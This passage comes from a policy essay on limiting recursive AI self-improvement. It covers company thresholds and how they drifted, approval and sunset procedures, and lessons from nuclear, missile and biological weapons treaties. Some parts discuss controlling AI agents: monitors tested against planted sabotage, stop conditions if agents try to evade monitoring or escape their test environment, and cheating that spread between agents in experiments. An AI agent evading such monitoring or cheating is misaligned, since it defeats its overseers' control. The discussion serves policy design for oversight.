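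The July threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two normal years. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, through more computing power and better methods, a doubled year would have to multiply it by 81.

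This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that because computing power drives part of AI progress, doubling the overall pace would require training methods to improve roughly two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour would have to speed up about tenfold today.

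If the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic might have passed it before clarifying the wording in April, since its research staff had already estimated a fourfold gain in March. But the old wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which fits the reading the company chose.

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was very close to the threshold it had set for itself. Its August risk report estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the risk report, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking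 that the company hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

Zinner traces what happened next through three versions of Anthropic's share-offering filing. On October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

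This comes close to the scenario in the small-steps argument. Anthropic crossed a line it had drawn itself, and nobody can name the day or the decision that took it across. But the line was well short of full recursive self-improvement, and the company eventually reported crossing it.

Crossing it also doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical development work, carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings for outside review. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Leading companies are a few months apart, so that condition may rarely hold.

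OpenAI's thresholds have been more stable since 2025. A model is High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement when it launched the model in November.

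Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as an example of crossing its threshold for accelerating research. By September 2025, the example was a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The second number is lower, but it applies to overall progress, so it isn't necessarily easier to reach.

### Learning or erosion?

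Companies should change a threshold when they learn that it was wrong. Anthropic's 2024 decision on self-replication looks like an example. The company justified the decision by how dangerous the ability was, and in the same revision added a threshold for something it considered more worrying.

OpenAI's 2025 revision was partly relabelling. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. But that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas High and Critical now describe the model's abilities before safeguards are applied. A more serious loosening was that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one, a condition that depends on what competitors do and not on how dangerous the model is.

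Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is harder to defend as learning. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the world could become less safe. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

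Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold at a suspicious time, just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it. But the company kept an important part of the protection. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how a misaligned model might cause harm and what it had done about it. The company had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting to cross the threshold.

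The July 2026 amendment is the most ambiguous. Anthropic wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, so excluding cases where progress is steady or slowing makes sense. But the amendment took effect a week before the date for which METR calculated a factor of 1.97. A company that changes its definition when it is within a few percent of the threshold will struggle to convince outsiders that it would have made the same change a year earlier.

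Mowshowitz expects companies to find a way round a threshold when the model that technically crossed it seems harmless, and to be cautious when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, thresholds matter less than the judgement of whoever runs the company. That judgement is a weak protection against drift because it can also shift gradually.

### Would a ban hold better?

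Raising an autonomy cap from 25% to 27% looks minor, and so does the next rise. The first exception to a ban is much easier to notice, for the same reason that zero makes a good focal point. A graduated limit can also weaken because it is troublesome to administer. Volokh writes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of giving up the rule that free speech doesn't protect obscenity, partly because judges found it so hard to decide what was obscene. A cap that required auditors to classify thousands of research tasks might be abandoned for the same reason.

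People can loosen a ban without changing its wording. "Human approval" might at first mean that someone spends two days studying a training plan, and eventually mean only that someone clicks a button. An exemption for safety research could grow to cover most of what a company does, as each successful application becomes a precedent for the next. OpenAI and Anthropic already use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, so a regulator under pressure could adopt the narrower meaning and declare that nobody had broken the law.

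A ban can also disappear all at once. The promise to hold back any model without adequate safeguards was the closest thing to a bright line in Anthropic's policy. It survived an earlier rewrite and lasted more than two years, but the company then dropped it in a single revision. A law would be harder to drop than a voluntary promise, but legislators would face the same argument about competitors. A ban therefore seems better at resisting small changes, but not necessarily at surviving a large one.

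### Guarding against drift

A fixed baseline makes gradual change visible. A company that compared each year only with the one before would report no acceleration in a year when its pace held steady, even if that pace had already doubled. OpenAI compares its researchers' output with their output in 2024. Anthropic uses the fastest progress it sustained without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. It also has to estimate how fast it would be progressing today without AI, which will get harder as fewer people remember working that way.

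Companies could also keep a list of the tasks they have handed over to AI, recording the date of each handover, who used to do the task, and whether anyone on staff still could. After every tenth task, people might decide whether they would approve of the whole list, in addition to any scheduled reviews. Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work would supply much of the data. Every few months, the company could have people do one of the listed tasks without AI to test whether it could still go back.

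Before approving a new use of agents, managers could also ask what further uses it would make easier. Volokh recommends that lawmakers ask this about new government powers. Too much of this caution can block useful steps. Someone might oppose letting agents speed up kernels, even though that seems harmless, for fear that unattended training runs will come next. Volokh suggests that combining proposals can sometimes avoid this problem. For example, a single law could allow agents to speed up kernels and forbid unattended training runs.

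It also helps to set a limit before anyone is close to it, when nobody knows which product it will delay. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, long before its models approached the thresholds for dangerous hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra because of those thresholds. But by November it was releasing two models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity, which the framework allows if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, so the early limit gained some time and protection but did not prevent the release.

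Limits set early will sometimes be wrong, as Anthropic's rule on self-replication apparently was. One compromise would be to let companies amend a threshold only for models they haven't started training. They could still correct mistakes, but they couldn't loosen the limit for a model that was about to cross it. Another useful option, mentioned in Anthropic's policy, is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

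Someone outside the company could also decide whether it has reached a threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues for this, noting that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR extensive access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its opinion, but Anthropic still decided whether the company had met the threshold. Who makes that decision matters a great deal because METR's estimate of the acceleration is so uncertain.

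## How would approvals, expiry dates and reviews work?

A law that forbids self-improvement until an agency approves it, as Khanna's bill would, needs a procedure for granting and ending approval. The procedure has to specify which events require a decision, what evidence the company must provide, what happens if the agency doesn't answer, and how long an approval lasts.

### When silence means yes

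Until 1962, an American company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. In September 1960 a newly hired reviewer, Frances Kelsey, got the application for thalidomide. She thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking the manufacturer for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress changed the law that year, so companies now have to wait until the FDA approves a new drug.

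The old law was default-on, meaning a company could go ahead unless someone stopped it. Kelsey had to object again and again to keep thalidomide off the market, and a busier reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. The new law is default-off, so a company can't go ahead without authorization.

The main drawback of default-off authorization is that harmless work has to wait for approval too. Officials may be slow to give it, because they may lose their jobs for approving something dangerous but probably won't for delaying a harmless application by six months.

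A law can use different defaults for different steps. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it needs approval to sell the drug. Similarly, a law on AI development might let a company's AI agents start small experiments a few days after the company gives notice, but require approval for a large training run or the first internal use of a more capable model.

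Two proposals for blocking dangerous models would allow models by default, but one makes it much harder for the government to block one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

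Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use, and the developer could presumably keep using it until the judge ruled. After the draft leaked in October, Anthropic promised to revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

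### Choosing the checkpoints

A decision checkpoint is a point that a project can't pass until someone makes and records a decision. Release is an obvious checkpoint, but a model may have spent months helping to build its successor by then. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new regulation but finds it fairly practical to require an evaluation before a model does this work.

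He is less convinced by proposals that companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. The most useful evidence would come from tests that give agents the same tools and permissions they would have in internal research.

A law can tie checkpoints to dates or to events. Fixed dates are hard to dodge, but a company that finished a new generation of AI every month would go through twelve of them between annual reviews. Checkpoints tied to events keep up with the research better, although companies can argue about whether an event has happened. The safest rule would probably use both, for example by requiring a review every 90 days and whenever a company switched its agents to a new model, doubled their computing power or gave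 them a new kind of access.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They would have to justify any significant change publicly within 30 days after making it, so a company could loosen a threshold before explaining why. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would review that figure at least every two years, but they could only raise it. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

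### Bans that expire and permissions that expire

Sunset clauses can apply to bans or to permissions, with opposite effects. Delay helps whoever likes what will happen if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no end date | The ban continues | Supporters of the ban |
| Ban that expires unless renewed | The activity becomes legal | Companies that want to resume |
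| Permission with no end date | The activity continues | Companies already doing it |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | The activity becomes illegal | Opponents of the activity |

The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" shows how much an expiry date can matter. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another gun bill, but then rejected that bill. The ban lapsed in September without its opponents having to win a repeal vote, even though a majority of senators had voted to keep it.

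An expiring ban on AI research would be hard to sustain because its supporters would have to win every renewal. If each annual renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the ban would have a 59% chance of surviving five of them. Companies with an expiring permission would face the same pressure, and could lose it if legislators were busy with something else, even if the research was going well.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are temporary bans. A provisional order would end after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding of risk. This protects companies from an official who forgets about an order or keeps it going out of spite. But the ban on a dangerous model could also lapse because officials couldn't gather new evidence in time, especially if the model had been switched off since the first order.

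An expiry date makes it easier to act before the evidence is good. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A temporary rule limits the risk of entrenchment, provided somebody collects the evidence needed to judge the rule later. California's SB 53 is meant to produce such evidence by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks.

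### Do expiry dates change outcomes?

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, is probably the best-known test of sunset clauses. It gave investigators new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a person between phones, and Congress extended them four times between December 2009 and May 2011 with little change.

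Officials had meanwhile used the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Many members of Congress didn't know this when they voted. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about it. A federal privacy board then reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the powers came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then restored them with a ban on bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

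The deadlines alone did little before 2013, since Congress kept renewing powers it poorly understood. The leak might have led to reform without a deadline, but defenders of the programme would have found it much easier to stall. Expiry dates seem to work best when the people voting learn something new before the vote. In AI research, they would need access to logs and incident reports that the company hasn't selected itself.

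Canada is a clearer case of a sunset clause working as intended. Its 2001 anti-terrorism law let police hold suspects preventively and made witnesses answer questions before a judge, but both powers had a five-year limit. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them, though Parliament brought them back in 2013.

American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) describes how 36 states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that would close public agencies unless legislators renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977. It has a permanent staff to investigate each agency and recommend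 changes, which may explain some of the difference. Deciding whether to renew a public agency is very different from deciding whether to let AI agents do research, but the states' experience suggests that an expiry date without a budget for reviews will often lead to automatic renewal.

Under American law, if a company applies on time to renew a federal licence for a continuing activity, the old licence generally stays valid past its expiry date until the agency decides. One of the reactors at Indian Point, a nuclear plant near New York City, ran for about five years past its 2013 expiry date under this rule. An AI licensing law would need to override the rule explicitly, or a 90-day permission could last for years.

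### What the current proposals reach

In September 2026, six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement with the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until early December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. Each company has until December 31 to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

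A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet examined any models. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and none of the listed commitments requires a company to wait for an audit before using a model internally or releasing it. The accord could still be useful, because finding outside auditors takes time and companies can start now without waiting for Congress.

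Senator Adam Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. That would give the government more power than the accord does, but a company could still use an unlicensed model to build the next one.

The FRONTIER Act goes further on internal use, though it mostly leaves the decision to the company. A large developer would have to set out in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. The largest developers would also need a licensed independent organisation to assess their safety practices continuously. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

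The emergency power would probably not stop ordinary self-improvement. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Agents could take over most of a company's research without creating an imminent risk of that kind. The bill went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

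| Proposal | Does it reach internal use in AI research? | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Not through the licence, which applies to release | The company can't release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, but the company decides unless there is an emergency order | The company can keep using the model |
| White House accord | Audits may examine it, but no listed commitment makes it wait for one | The company can keep using the model |

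In September, more than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the summer's incidents with AI agents. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to this request because it would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

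### One authorization, step by step

Suppose a company wants to let AI agents run experiments on training methods for 90 days without a person approving each one. Under default-off authorization, its permission might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Term | What the permission says |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named model may run up to 10,000 experiments of at most 10²⁰ operations each. Agents may not start larger runs, use the internet or change their own permissions |
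| Evidence | The company first runs 1,000 of these experiments under supervision, tests whether its monitors catch planted sabotage, and shows that staff can stop every agent within ten minutes |
| Stop conditions | All agents stop if one tries to evade monitoring or leave its test environment, or if the monitors fail for more than an hour. Agents also stop work on any method that makes training more than 10% cheaper until a person has studied it |
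| Logs | The company records every instruction, command, computing job and change of permissions on a system that agents can't edit |
| Review date | The company applies for renewal by day 60, and the reviewer answers by day 80 |
| Missed review | The permission ends on day 90. Agents save their work within 24 hours and start nothing new without a person's approval |

The supervised trial provides only limited evidence of safety. If the company runs 1,000 experiments without a serious breach, it can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no breaches would be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). But a 0.3% rate would still produce about 30 breaches in the 10,000 experiments the company wants to run. To be 95% confident that the expected number of breaches is below one, it would need about 30,000 experiments without a breach, three times as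 many as it plans.

The reviewer could therefore start with a smaller permission, perhaps for 1,000 unattended experiments, and expand it as the record grows. Because cheating spread between agents in Vaid's experiments, the record would have to come from agents working in the same kind of team.

The stop on cheaper training methods addresses a different problem, which is that small experiments might produce a breakthrough even if every agent follows the rules. The company would keep the discovery, but a person would have to understand it before agents built on it.

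The rules also have to settle who bears the consequences if the reviewer misses the day 80 deadline. If the permission always ended on day 90, the company would suffer for the reviewer's mistake, and an official could end the research by losing the paperwork. If the permission continued automatically, the company would gain from every delay and might send the reviewer too many documents to read in time. One compromise is a single 14-day extension at a tenth of the normal scale, after which the permission ends whatever the reason for the delay. The agents could finish useful work during the extension, but neither side would gain much from delay.

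At the review, the company should have to justify the permission as if applying for the first time. Asking only whether anything has gone wrong since the last review would make gradual drift more likely.

### How the procedure can fail

Outsiders can't easily tell from a high approval rate whether a regulator reviews applications carefully. The US court that considers secret surveillance requests turned down about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. But its presiding judge found that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially during review. Applicants may also avoid making requests they expect the court to refuse. An AI regulator could publish how many applications changed during review and how many companies withdrew theirs, so that outsiders wouldn't have to rely on the approval rate. Neither number would prove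 that the reviews were good, since changes can be trivial.

Decisions can also take longer than the research. Suppose companies file 12 applications a month and the reviewer can handle ten. After a year, 24 are waiting, and a new application waits more than two months for review. Approving applications automatically after 30 days without a decision would prevent this backlog, but about two a month would go through unread. A longer queue protects people from dangerous research, but it also builds political pressure to abandon the system. It would be better to charge companies enough to pay for more reviewers and to let routine experiments go ahead once the company has notified the reviewer.

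If a new generation of models appears every month, a company may want to use the next model before even a quick reviewer has examined the evidence on the current one. Tying each permission to a named model would stop it from carrying over to later models, but it would also mean more applications. At that pace, the law would probably need a waiting period as well.

Emergency exceptions can become normal even with an annual expiry date. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored that duty for decades.

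An AI company might ask to use an unapproved model for research immediately to stop a cyberattack. The reason may be good, but cyberattacks will keep happening, so the company could keep asking. A law could limit emergency permissions to 14 days in any six months, allow only work on the emergency itself, and make the company apply in the ordinary way if it wants to continue. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a fresh finding is a useful check on repeated bans, and a law could require the same for repeated permissions. Each finding would need new evidence, because otherwise an official could reuse the previous one with a new date.

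## What do limits and bans on weapons show?

A regulator can ask for a company's logs before renewing its permission. Countries that limit each other's weapons have no regulator above them, so each must check for itself whether the others are complying. They have tried both partial limits and total bans, sometimes on the same weapon.

| Treaty | What it limits | How countries check |
|---|---|---|
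| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | From a distance |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range nuclear missiles | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections |
| Threshold Test Ban (1974) | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic waves, plus on-site measurement from 1990 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001 |
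| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | All nuclear explosions | A global sensor network, with inspections only once it is in force |

### Three limits on nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban limited nuclear tests by place, banning them where other countries could detect them from far away. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for them and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the two countries moved their tests underground and kept developing new warheads.

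The Threshold Test Ban limited the size of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace how the United States chose this limit. The head of its arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons plans.

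The limit was also not due to take effect until almost two years after both countries signed the treaty, and the United States used that time to test warheads two to seven times over the limit. The SAFE AI Act draft would give AI companies 18 months before most of its measures applied, and they could likewise use that time to rush through large training runs.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty set the limit on nuclear explosions at zero. Its first article bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The last phrase closed a loophole for explosions described as peaceful. The Soviet Union had set off more than 100 of these, for example to dig canals, and India had called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful.

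Even a total ban on nuclear tests has to define what counts as a test. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). They can still experiment with nuclear material as long as they don't produce such a reaction.

The treaty is still not in force. It can't take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine haven't, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. But countries have mostly behaved as if it were in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that only North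 Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests, but none had taken place by September 2026. The main nuclear powers have probably found it easier to refrain from testing because they already had data from more than 2,000 explosions.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

Under the threshold treaty, each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. Analysts measured the height of the first waves to reach each station, divided it by the length of one wave cycle, took the logarithm and corrected for distance. Averaging many stations gave the explosion's magnitude, *m*. They then worked out the yield *q*, in kilotons, from a formula fitted to tests of known size:

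*m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *q* + site correction

The site correction caused most of the trouble. The United States had fitted the formula mainly to its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits waves better, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. If *B* is about 0.8, leaving out a correction of 0.3 makes every Soviet test look 2.4 times its real size. Americans had seen a similar effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

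When the US Air Force began reporting on compliance in 1976, it estimated that some Soviet tests were well over the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific reviewers agreed the next year that the estimates needed a site correction, but they cautiously recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so tests near the limit could still look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

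Most of the evidence favoured a correction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did when analysts used the same methods. Van der Vink directed that study, so it doesn't independently confirm his later article. But researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. Some critics thought the correction was a mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of adopting it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union.

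Even a perfect correction would have left random error. Officials described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the limit. A single estimate of 200 was weak evidence of a violation, but a series of tests could provide much stronger evidence. If a country ran 20 tests at 200 kilotons, the average estimate would be a third over the limit, with a random error of only about 8%.

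Averaging doesn't remove a mistake in the site correction, because the mistake shifts every estimate the same way. A cap on AI capability would have the same problem if a benchmark consistently favoured one company's models, however many times the regulator ran it.

The obvious remedy was to compare the seismic signals with explosions of known size at each test site. The treaty provided for exchanging this data, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification partly because some senators doubted the measurements, which were hard to improve without the data.

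Presidents also had their own reasons to delay. Carter wanted a complete ban and feared that senators would attach conditions ruling one out to the threshold treaty. Reagan and Bush opposed further limits on testing. Reagan also demanded a new method of checking yields, which tracked the shock wave with a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, the yield of an American test was reportedly 155 to 163 kilotons when measured by cable and 140 when measured by Soviet seismic stations. American officials insisted that the test had been within the limit.

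The two countries agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after Nixon signed it. Since 1976 they had carried out about 500 underground explosions. Both had promised to respect the treaty's limit during that time, although neither had ratified it.

### When zero is easier to check

Under a total ban on nuclear explosions, inspectors only have to show that an explosion took place and that it was nuclear, without measuring its yield. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, says the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. That threshold is about one three-hundredth of the old 150-kiloton limit.

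On seismic instruments, small nuclear explosions can look like earthquakes or mine blasts. A country could also muffle a small bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which the Office of Technology Assessment estimated could make the signal up to 70 times weaker. So a test ban without inspections also has a threshold in practice, set by the smallest explosion the instruments can identify.

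A current dispute concerns a possible test below that threshold. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test near Lop Nur, its former test site, on June 22, 2020. The network detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the data aren't enough to identify the cause. China denies the accusation. An inspection soon afterwards might have settled the question, but countries can't request one until the treaty is in force.

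A total ban had a clearer advantage over a limit in the case of missiles. SALT I capped launchers because the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it didn't limit warheads, so both countries were free to put several on each missile, and the Soviet SS-18 could carry ten.

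SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, needed much more detail. For example, neither side could enlarge a missile silo by more than 32%, according to The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so if either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as having them.

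The INF Treaty avoided much of the difficulty of counting missiles by eliminating a whole class of them. According to Santa Clara University's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Reagan proposed zero in 1981, and the Soviet Union replied with a ceiling of 300. The two sides settled on 100 warheads each in 1986 and on zero in 1987. Under a ceiling of 100, an inspector who found a missile would have had to count all the others, many of them mobile, before alleging a breach. Once the two countries had destroyed their missiles, about 2,700 in all, any missile of that class was a breach.

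The ban on missiles like the Soviet SS-20 worked only as long as inspectors could tell them from legal ones. The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, a legal longer-range missile whose first stage resembled the SS-20's, so American inspectors monitored the gates of the factory at Votkinsk to check what came out.

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. By 2014 the United States had concluded that Russia was violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The ban didn't cover sea-based missiles, which countries could test from fixed launchers on land. American officials later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at shorter range from a mobile one, so that each test of the banned weapon would look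 legal. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Does a partial limit lead to a ban?

It took just over a year to go from a 100-warhead ceiling on missiles to a complete ban, but 33 years to go from a partial nuclear test ban to a comprehensive one. The parties to the 1963 and 1974 test treaties had declared that they intended to end all nuclear tests, so that commitment doesn't seem to have been enough. In 1987 both leaders were willing to give up the missiles, whereas American presidents in the 1980s still wanted to test nuclear weapons.

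A partial limit can also remove the pressure for a fuller one. Many people opposed nuclear tests because of the fallout, and protests faded after 1963 even though testing continued. A law barring AI agents from launching large training runs on their own might similarly reassure the public while companies automated nearly everything else.

Carter's officials feared that ratifying the threshold treaty would prevent a full test ban, while opponents of a ban feared that it would lead to one. The treaty's most useful contribution may have been the precedent it set for intrusive checks. From 1986, scientists also installed seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and van der Vink and Paine expected that network to provide the technical basis for monitoring a full ban.

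The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the two countries start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor, but build a monitoring network meant for 1 or 2 kilotons. They would then lower the limit as they learned how well the network worked. A government could similarly begin by requiring approval only for the largest training runs, while auditors logged much smaller ones. It could then tighten the limit without first building a new inspection system.

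### The biological and chemical bans

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

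Without inspections, other countries may therefore take a signature on a ban as evidence that a programme has ended, and when something suspicious happens, an innocent explanation is hard to rule out. Inspections can also miss violations, since a laboratory can hide or remove equipment. But after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, British and American teams visited four of its sites and found equipment that made little sense for peaceful research. The scientist's information helped them know where to look and what to ask. Whistleblowers at AI companies could help inspectors in the same way.

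Countries later spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. AI companies would probably make both arguments.

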